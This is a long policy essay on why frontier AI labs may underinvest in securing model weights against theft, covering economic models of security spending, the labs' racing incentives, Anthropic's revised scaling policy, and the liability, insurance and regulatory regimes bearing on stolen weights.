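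| $5 billion | Nothing, leaving 30% | $7.2 billion, leaving 12% |

Given what SL5 would cost, the last row is closest to the problem of stopping a top state attacker. In that case, the lab gains nothing by starting to spend on security, while the public would want it to spend billions.

Gordon and Loeb found that companies may rationally give up on protecting very exposed assets. In one version of their model, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one example, the company should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10 per cent, because the asset is already fairly safe, or above about 70 per cent, because spending would achieve too little. A lab convinced that a determined state will get in anyway could use the same reasoning to justify doing very little to stop states.

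### What would a theft cost the lab?

This calculation depends on the private loss, and a lab's market value is only a rough guide to it. If investors value a lab at $1 trillion, a $5 billion loss is 0.5 per cent of that. The loss from the theft of the lab's best model could be that small because the lab would still have the model, its customers, its chips and its staff, and much of its market value would depend on models it had not yet trained. A thief short of chips also could not take many of the lab's customers.

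A lab has less reason to prevent a theft if it can keep the theft secret, because the largest private cost might be the reaction of customers, investors and governments, who can react only if they find out. Suppose the thief's use of the model costs the lab $1 billion in sales, and news of the theft would cut the lab's $1 trillion market value by 4 per cent, or $40 billion. If one theft in ten becomes public, the expected private loss from a theft is $1 billion plus a tenth of $40 billion, or $5 billion. If every theft became public, the loss would be $41 billion. With the original α, the lab would then spend about $734 million on security and cut the risk to 1.9 per cent, much closer to what the public would want.

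A lab also has a reason not to look too hard for theft, because it may have to disclose what it finds. Better monitoring can stop a theft in progress, but it can also reveal one that has already succeeded.

The social loss could be smaller than the private loss. If a thief only sold the same answers more cheaply, the lab's lost sales would mostly be a gain for the thief and its customers, though over time labs might train fewer new models if they could not profit from them. The argument that the social loss is much larger therefore depends on other uses of the model, such as weapons development or surveillance, or on a race between states that leaves less time for caution. A $100 billion social loss is plausible for a model that contributes a great deal to these, but far too high for one that doesn't. Liability rules could make the lab bear some of the social loss.

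### When a rival is easier to rob

Labs also affect one another's security. If several labs have similar models, an attacker who wants a model that capable needs to steal from only one of them.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways in which people's efforts can combine to make a system reliable. With "total effort", reliability depends on the sum of what everyone does. With "weakest link", it depends on whoever does least, and with "best shot", on whoever does most. People weigh their effort against their own benefit, so in all three cases they may do less than would be best for the group.

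Keeping a given level of AI ability away from thieves is mostly a weakest-link problem. Suppose Lab A has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights, Lab B has a 30 per cent chance, and the two models are equally good. If the thefts are independent, the combined risk that at least one model is stolen is 33.5 per cent. If A spends heavily to cut its risk to 1 per cent, the combined risk falls only to 30.7 per cent. If B cuts its risk to 5 per cent instead, the combined risk falls below 10 per cent. A's extra spending helps the public even less if the attacker picks the easier target.

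In Varian's weakest-link case, nobody gains from making more effort than the person who makes the least. At best, the group reaches the level preferred by the member whose benefit from effort is lowest relative to its cost. Among labs, that might be a struggling company with little reputation to lose. A richer lab could find it cheaper to pay for improvements at the weak lab than to strengthen its own defences further, but few companies would subsidise a competitor.

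Better chips and methods of checking software are closer to the total effort case, because every lab can build on the results. The lab that values them most tends to pay for them while the others free-ride. Detecting a shared flaw is closer to the best shot case, because one lab that finds it and warns the rest can protect them all. The State Department did much the same for the other victims of the Microsoft break-in.

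Labs do not fit the weakest-link pattern perfectly, because each still has private reasons to be more secure than a careless rival. Lab A does not want a competitor to have its model, which may well be better than that of its careless rival, Lab B. A may also hope that thieves will go to B instead, which would benefit A but do little for the public. This hope could even lead labs to overspend on measures that mainly divert thieves to other labs, but only if thieves can tell which lab is better protected.

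### Buyers and investors can't see security

Customers have the same difficulty and, like used-car buyers, won't pay extra for quality they can't check. If a lab earns $20 billion a year from customers who would pay 1 per cent more for strong weight security, that security could bring in $200 million a year, nearly enough to cover the $224 million in the first example. But if customers can't distinguish that lab from one that merely claims to be secure, neither lab gets the extra money.

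Most customers would probably not pay much for weight security even if they could see it. A bank cares whether a lab leaks the bank's data, but it can keep using the lab's model after somebody steals a copy. Better information about labs' security would help customers buy the protection they want, but it would do much less for people harmed by a stolen model.

Investors have a more direct interest, because a theft could cut the value of their shares. But they can see the cost of security much more easily than its benefits. A manager who cuts the security budget by $200 million adds that amount to this year's profit, and the extra risk doesn't appear in the accounts. Investors can't learn much from a clean record either, even if every theft becomes public. A lab with a 5.5 per cent yearly risk of theft has a 75 per cent chance of going five years without one, compared with 94 per cent for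 a lab with a 1.2 per cent risk.

### Security in a race

Strict security can also slow research, which matters more when a competitor is close behind. Suppose two labs, A and B, each expect to earn $10 billion. Careful security costs a lab $1 billion in money and delay. A lab that hurries avoids this cost but has an expected loss of $2 billion from theft. If only one lab hurries, it takes $3 billion of business from the other. Each cell of the table gives A's profit followed by B's, in billions of dollars.

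| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 9, 9 | 6, 11 |
| A hurries | 11, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B is careful, A earns $11 billion by hurrying and $9 billion by being careful. If B hurries, A earns $8 billion by hurrying and $6 billion by being careful. A therefore earns more by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both hurry and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $9 billion if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The labs themselves are worse off, even without counting the harm to outsiders.

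The result depends on three quantities: the cost of care (*c*, here $1 billion), the lab's own theft losses that care prevents (*d*, $2 billion), and the business a careful lab loses to a rival that rushes (*g*, $3 billion).

| Size of the theft losses prevented | What the labs do | Who would gain if both were careful |
|---|---|---|
| *d* below *c* | Both hurry | Only outsiders |
| *d* between *c* and *c* + *g* | Both hurry | Both labs and outsiders |
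| *d* above *c* + *g* | Both are careful | They already are |

Only the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement between the labs would benefit both. In the top row, the labs would have no reason to make one, and somebody else would have to change their costs. In the bottom row, no outside help is necessary. The labs can also be in different rows. If A is in the middle row and B is in the top one, A would sign an agreement that B would refuse.

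Real labs face this choice repeatedly, so one lab could stay careful as long as the other does and punish it for hurrying. This can sustain cooperation when each lab can see what the other does. Cooperating on security is much harder because a lab can't inspect its rival's access lists and may learn that the rival was cutting corners only after a theft.

### Anthropic's argument about its competitors

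Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The original policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped that commitment, citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

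The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It includes security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic recommends that level for models that could provide the scarce expertise needed for new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. On its own, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections and to carry out ambitious security research. It had launched the first of those projects by April, according to Anthropic (2026).

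Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July without changing this division. The revisions clarified the thresholds, for example, and gave the company's oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.4 (2026) still says that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, though it does make three commitments that depend on competitors.

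| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
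| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the likeliest situation is missing: Anthropic has no significant lead, and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. In the two-lab game, this is the column where B hurries. The policy makes no promise there, and thezvi presumes that Anthropic would go ahead.

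The second promise also depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is very hard to get. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a situation applies. If there were four such competitors and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of supplying convincing evidence, Anthropic would have convincing evidence about all four only about 6 per cent of the time.

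Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how Anthropic changed the level of protection its policy starts from. They published the assessment with GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, but the views are their own. The old policy started from strong protections, with a footnote that let Anthropic weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters when labs cannot see what the others are doing. If every lab followed the old rule, they would all begin with strong security, whereas if every lab followed the new one and none had a clear lead, each could wait indefinitely for the others.

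Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping the pause. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals. It still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

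They became more positive after studying the policy. Existing protections stayed in place, and Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports that cover some internal models as well as public ones. They agreed that the collective action problem is real and had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

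Anthropic's argument could be right even though it excuses the company from a large expense. Google DeepMind has also said that its adoption of stronger security might depend on what other developers do. But the argument is stronger for a pause, which is certain to shrink a lab's lead, than for protecting weights, which may preserve that lead by keeping a rival from copying the model. A careful developer that stays ahead to influence the industry achieves little if a careless one can steal its work.

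Competition doesn't explain every weakening of the policy either. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that security standard. The standard's scope had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic did not mention competitors in its stated reason, which was that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risks the standard was meant to address.

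### Do labs already have reason enough?

The opposite view is that a lab will guard its most valuable asset without outside pressure. Jeffrey Ladish partly agreed in a February 2024 talk, saying that weights are extremely valuable property and that most people at these companies don't want bad things to happen. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of the talk, though no law required the company to hire them.

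The worked example supports this view up to a point. With $5 billion of its own to lose, the lab cut the risk of theft from 30 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Spending the amount that is best for the public would have cut it to 1.2 per cent, so the lab achieved about 85 per cent of that reduction by acting in its own interest. If the lab had $50 billion to lose, it would spend about $816 million and cut the risk to 1.7 per cent. If a theft would do that much damage to a lab, and security is fairly cheap, we should expect labs to do nearly enough by themselves.

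But this view doesn't easily explain why two of the richest labs still appeared to be at or just below SL3 in December 2026, since a company would want protection against criminals and industrial spies for its own sake. The labs may expect to lose less from a theft than outsiders assume, or may judge that they would lose more from delay. Incentives may also have little to do with it. Labs have grown very quickly, experienced security staff are scarce, and some of the equipment does not exist yet, so even a lab with every reason to be secure could take years to become so. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes.

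Labs have a much weaker financial reason to protect their weights against top states. Ladish thought that existing incentives might get labs to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 could take about a third of an AI company's budget and put the companies that paid for it at a competitive disadvantage. If the risk of theft starts at 30 per cent a year, a lab that would lose $5 billion from a theft should never spend more than $1.5 billion a year on preventing it, however well the spending works. For a lab with a $20 billion annual budget, a third is nearly $7 billion. At the same starting risk, a theft would have to cost that lab more than $22 billion before SL5 could pay for itself, even if SL5 removed the risk completely.

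## Who pays when weights are stolen?

Most of the loss from a stolen model would probably fall on people who had no part in protecting it. Suppose a foreign state copies a lab's weights from a cloud provider's data centre, and a criminal group obtains the copy and uses it to shut down hospitals and factories. The total loss is $100 billion, and the lab bears $5 billion of it. The victims bear the other $95 billion unless a court, a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else.

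| Party | What it stands to lose | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Sales, repairs, legal costs | It still has the model, and an insurer may pay part |
| Its investors | Part of the value of their shares | They can't lose more than they invested |
| Its cloud provider | Customers, and any claim by the lab | Contracts usually cap what it owes |
| Its insurer | The amount insured | The policy's ceiling and exclusions |
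| People harmed with the model | Health, property, income | Nothing, unless they win compensation |

Amazon's standard cloud contract limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For a frontier lab, that would be a large sum, and the lab can negotiate its own terms, which neither side publishes. The hospitals never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't bind them, and they could try to sue the cloud provider as well as the lab.

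### Could the victims sue the lab?

Criminals are hard to find, and foreign states are largely immune from suit in American courts, so the lab is the obvious defendant. To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it took too little care, and that this caused a harm the law compensates.

The best-known test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, times the resulting loss, *L*. In the earlier spending example, raising security spending from $224 million to $1.17 billion costs about $950 million and reduces the combined expected loss to the lab and everyone else by $4.3 billion. A lab that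 refused to spend the extra money would be negligent under this test, even though refusing is in its own interest. Because *L* includes the victims' losses, a negligence rule that worked perfectly would align the lab's interest with the public's.

Nobody has measured *B*, *P* or *L* for a lab, and courts often look at what similar companies do instead. That could favour labs, since Anthropic has said that no frontier developer protects its best models well enough. But Hand had already rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had each lost a barge in a storm because they had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, and Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

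The lab's next defence is that somebody else committed the crime. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner sued companies that had made fertiliser ingredients allegedly used in the bomb. An appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the bombers' acts had broken the chain of responsibility. But after the September 2001 attacks, a federal judge let people hurt on the ground sue the airlines, the airport security companies and Boeing, because hijacking was a danger that screening and cockpit doors were supposed to prevent.

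A crime is a weaker excuse for carelessness when the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. This clearly applies to the theft of weights, but less clearly to the hospital attack, which is a second crime by different people. The closest everyday parallel is a stolen vehicle. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck unattended with the key in it, and a thief ran somebody over. The court held the truck's owner liable, but many other courts have refused to do so in similar cases. Labs have made it harder to say that they couldn't foresee a theft. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing document describes its weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage.

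Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The victim normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the lab had taken proper care. Suppose a security measure would have cut the chance of theft from 30 to 20 per cent. It could be worth many times its cost under Hand's formula, but it would have prevented only one theft in three, so the lab can truthfully say that the state would probably have stolen the weights anyway.

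The victim also has to connect the harm to the stolen model. If the criminals had a 50 per cent chance of success with the stolen model and would have had a 30 per cent chance with a free open-weight one, the stolen model made the difference in only 40 per cent of successful attacks. Each victim would fail to prove causation, even though the theft made the attacks more likely to succeed. Victims might not even know which model the criminals used.

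Even a victim who proves all this may recover only part of the loss. American courts usually don't compensate people for financial losses unless they were also injured or their own property was damaged. An injured patient could claim, but a supplier that lost orders because a factory closed usually could not.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The law doesn't define "unreleased". The term presumably covers any weights the lab has not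 published, including those of a model the public can use, but a lab could argue that it means only models nobody outside can use yet.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A lab could satisfy it with a framework in which it promises to stop criminals but openly excludes state attackers. A lab that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a breach of the framework, which matters because outsiders can rarely see one.

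New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version passed by the legislature in 2025 required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Developers would also have had to report unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights, as an event that increases the risk of critical harm, according to Alston & Bird. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The new text copies California's wording on weights almost exactly (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

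On paper, the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Its preamble mentions model theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories set a security goal stating which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

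| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute that triggers it | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Attackers named | "Internal or external parties" | The same | Insiders, non-state outsiders, other expected attackers |
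| Must a lab report a theft that has hurt nobody? | No | No | Yes, under the Code |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 5 days for stolen weights |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

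The two states' reporting rules would miss the most likely kind of theft, in which a government quietly runs the stolen model in its own data centre. A lab has to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack by the model that does more than $1 billion of damage. Quiet use might cause no injury that anyone could trace, so the lab could know about the theft for years without having to tell either state. Anthropic (2026) has proposed making the theft itself reportable.

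The American fines are also too small to affect a security budget. The lab in the earlier example would save $224 million by not spending on security, which is about 75 times a $3 million fine. A European fine of 3 per cent of revenue would cost a lab with $20 billion in revenue $600 million, which is large enough to matter. No public record shows that a regulator has fined a lab under any of these laws for protecting its weights badly.

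Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* observes that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show how they do it. That disclosure can still help a victim in court, because both state laws leave existing legal duties in place. New York's gives victims no new right to sue and lets a developer argue that somebody else caused the harm, but a victim suing for negligence could still use the developer's failure to follow its safety framework as evidence.

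A lab whose weights are stolen can seek compensation under trade secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so a lab with very poor security could lose its claim against a rival that used its weights. The standard is modest, though. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to learn about a secret process. The court ruled for DuPont, saying it did not expect the company to put a roof over an unfinished plant to prevent aerial spying. A lab could probably meet the standard even if its security could not stop a state, but a court order would do little against a state.

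### What breached companies have paid

Economists use event studies to estimate what a breach costs shareholders. These studies compare a company's share price after the news with what it would have been had it moved with the market as usual.

The fall in a company's share price after a breach varies with what the thieves took. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) studied 43 breaches and found that share prices fell by about 5.5 per cent when intruders got confidential information, but did not change significantly otherwise. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found an average fall of 2.1 per cent within two days across 66 breaches. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a fall of only 0.6 per cent on the day of the announcement across 79 privacy breaches. In 2018, the Council of Economic Advisers put the average loss at about 0.8 per cent, or $498 million.

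For a lab worth $1 trillion, a fall of 0.8 per cent would be $8 billion and one of 5.5 per cent $55 billion. The 4 per cent fall in the earlier example is therefore plausible but towards the high end. The studies cover only breaches that became public, and most victims lost customers' data rather than their main product. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied 188 attacks and found a clear shareholder loss, of around 1 per cent, only when thieves took customers' financial information.

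Some companies have lost far more. F5's shares fell by about 10 per cent after it disclosed that a state had stolen its source code, and SolarWinds lost about 35 per cent of its value in the weeks after its breach became public. Both sell products that customers install deep inside their own networks, so a breach gives those customers a direct reason to leave, which a lab's customers would mostly lack.

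The government's reaction to a theft might cost a lab more than its customers' reaction. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended all customer access until the restrictions were lifted. A theft could give officials a reason to impose similar restrictions.

A company can pay heavily after a state attacks it. In 2019 Equifax, an American credit agency, agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million after intruders took the records of 147 million people. US prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. But Equifax knew whose data it had held, and consumer protection agencies pressed those people's case, whereas the people harmed with a stolen model might not be on any list. A company may also have to settle with its own shareholders, as SolarWinds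 did for $26 million after its breach let Russian spies into other organisations' networks.

Regulators have also tried to punish companies for misleading investors about their security. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and failed to keep adequate internal controls. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, ruling that the law on accounting controls did not cover cybersecurity. He let the SEC pursue claims about a security statement on the company's website, but the SEC dropped them in November 2025.

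The outcome makes it harder to use securities law against bad security, as opposed to false claims about security. Listed companies must still disclose cyber incidents under rules the SEC adopted in 2023. They have four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. A lab that goes public would therefore have to report a material theft even if nobody had been injured. But materiality depends on the effect on investors, not the harm to the public, and a $5 billion loss at a $1 trillion company might not be material.

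Anthropic published its listing document on 26 October 2026. In it, the company describes its weights as a target for states and warns that competitors could use copied models to sell similar products more cheaply and without its safety controls. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Companies write these sections largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave anything out. The sections confirm that theft is possible, but investors can't use them to tell a lab with a 1 per cent risk of theft from one with a 6 per cent risk.

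### Would an insurer pay?

A typical cyber policy covers the cost of investigating a breach, restoring systems, lost business during an outage, and claims by people whose data leaked. It usually doesn't cover the value of stolen trade secrets, which is most of what the lab would lose. Cover for AI harms is also limited. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though a source said that figure was too high. The full $300 million would cover 0.3 per cent of the $100 billion loss.

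Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is easy to believe, since Munich Re, which insures other insurers, estimated that cyber insurance premiums worldwide came to about $15 billion in 2024, less than a sixth of the loss in this example.

Insurers also try to avoid paying for the acts of states. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that the US government later attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required some connection to military action, which an attack on a drug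 company's computers did not have. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required clearer exclusions since March 2023. Its members' stand-alone cyber policies must exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair another state's ability to function or defend itself. Copying a lab's weights might not do that, so a policy with only the minimum exclusion could still cover the theft. An insurer can write a broader exclusion, but it and the lab would then have to argue over who stole the weights.

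An insurer could in principle make labs safer by charging careful ones less, but the discount would probably be too small to pay for the extra security. Suppose a lab buys $1 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected payout. Cutting the risk of theft from 5.5 to 1.2 per cent would save it about $43 million a year in premiums, but the security would cost $950 million. The savings would match that cost only if the lab bought more than $22 billion of cover, which is more than the world's cyber insurers collect in premiums in a year.

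Evidence from ordinary companies is not encouraging either. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) examined how American insurers priced cyber policies and found that some paid little or no attention to the customer's security. A 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security much less than its supporters had hoped. Insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020, and many began to require a second login step as well as a password. These requirements are an improvement but still fall far short of SL3.

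### When the lab cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why liability doesn't make a company careful enough when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A company with $10 billion loses $10 billion whether the court orders it to pay $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it treats any larger harm as a $10 billion harm.

How serious this is depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it fell short of the required care. The table uses the earlier spending example, in which the risk starts at 30 per cent and the first $50 million halves it, but a theft would now do $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. For simplicity, the lab loses only what it has to pay the victims. The best level of spending for the public is then $3.82 billion.

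| What the lab could pay | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $224 million | $224 million |
| $131 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.35 billion |
| $300 billion | $2.07 billion | $3.82 billion |
| $1 trillion | $3.82 billion | $3.82 billion |

The second row is roughly Anthropic's position before its listing, when it had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). For a lab with that much to lose, meeting the standard of care would cost $3.82 billion. Ignoring the standard would cost $2.75 billion ($1.35 billion for security and $1.4 billion in expected damages), so the lab would choose to be negligent.

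Under strict liability, a lab with $300 billion at stake acts as though the harm were $300 billion, so it takes less than full care. Under negligence, the same lab takes full care, because avoiding liability is worth more to it than the cost of the extra security. In this example, a lab needs at least $250 billion at stake to take full care under negligence, and the whole $1 trillion under strict liability.

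Cash is an imperfect measure of what a lab could pay. A lab could also sell its chips or issue shares, but both might be worth little after a catastrophe, and other creditors would compete for the money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A lab owned by a larger company, as Google DeepMind is, may have more to lose, unless the parent is structured so that victims can claim only the subsidiary's assets.

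### Should the lab pay however careful it was?

Courts apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, and at least one has applied it after a theft. In 1973, thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken. The explosion damaged buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's supreme court ruled that the companies responsible for the site were liable without proof of carelessness, because it was foreseeable that thieves might do this. To apply strict liability to stolen model weights, a court would have to decide that storing them is comparably dangerous, and no court has done so.

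The main advantage of strict liability is that a court doesn't have to decide how much security is enough. That is a hard question even for the experts RAND consulted, and much of the evidence is secret. A strictly liable lab also has a reason to consider the risks of decisions that no negligence case would examine, such as whether to run the model at 100 sites instead of ten, or whether to train it at all.

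One objection is that the rule punishes the victim of a crime. It is strongest when the theft is a top-priority state operation. If no affordable measure would have stopped the thief, liability can't improve security, and the lab might reasonably ask why it should pay for a failure of national defence. But compensation doesn't have to imply blame. Somebody has to bear the $95 billion, and the lab, unlike the hospitals, chose to create the weights and earned money from them.

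I worry more about the effect on disclosure. A lab that admits a theft helps the victims sue it, which gives it another reason not to look for one. If victims could trace the harm to the lab in only one case in ten, a strictly liable lab would expect to pay $9.5 billion after a theft instead of $95 billion. Counting its own $5 billion loss as well, it would spend about $416 million on security, well short of the $1.17 billion that would be best for the public, and leave a 3.2 per cent risk of theft. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) showed that courts can correct for this by multiplying damages, here by ten. The award would then be $950 billion, about seven times the cash Anthropic had, and the lab would have even more reason to hide the theft.

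The last objection is that courts could not make a lab pay for a catastrophe, since the lab would be bankrupt and many of the victims dead. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. A lab whose stolen model did $100 million of damage might then also pay for the disaster it had risked. The lab would pay while it still could, but the court would have to guess the odds of something that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would usually limit them in this example to less than $1 billion.

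The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will extend strict liability to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to pay for injuries and property damage caused by defects, including some security defects. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it didn't put the product on the market. A lab could argue this about a stolen copy, especially if it had kept the model for internal use.

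Strict liability therefore seems most useful for harms that victims can trace to a lab and that the lab can pay for, perhaps up to tens of billions of dollars for the richest. For larger harms, negligence does better in the table, but only if a court can set the right standard of care and victims can prove that the lab didn't meet it. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules set in advance have the advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape being sued for it. Both conditions apply to the theft of a frontier model.

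## Which incentive changes would shift the balance?

Binding rules with outside audits could probably bring the leading labs to SL3 and later to SL4. They would do much less against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Labs would also need government help, new hardware or measures that make stolen weights less useful to defend against those operations. A proposal can help by making theft harder or more expensive, by reducing the thief's gain, or by making the lab bear more of the loss.

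*AI Security Priorities* estimates that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to labs and could profit from several of the recommendations. They disclosed the conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the paper.

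### Binding standards with outside audits

A binding standard makes theft harder by forcing labs to buy protection they would otherwise skip. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require large developers to publish a framework covering weight security, meet federal minimum requirements and undergo annual independent audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill was still in committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A broader House draft would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government office that tests AI models, certify the auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

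OpenAI supports required outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups go further and ask that the government, not the companies, write the standards. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would add a power to block unsafe models but also override state AI laws.

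Who writes the standard matters more than the audit, because an auditor can truthfully confirm that a lab follows its own framework even if that framework doesn't cover state attackers.

American defence contracting shows the risk of letting companies grade their own security. From the end of 2017, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified military information had to meet 110 security requirements, and for years most of them vouched for their own compliance. In January 2021 one contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale that runs from minus 203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant put the real score at minus 142. MORSECORP left the old score in place for another 11 months, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

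The Pentagon responded to this kind of problem with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win work. It published the first version in January 2020 but scheduled the general start of outside assessments for November 2026. The strictest level, which adds 24 requirements aimed at state attackers and uses government assessors, starts later. This delay suggests that setting up an audit system could take longer than reaching SL4. CMMC's history is good evidence that self-grading fails, but nobody has yet shown that certified contractors lose fewer secrets.

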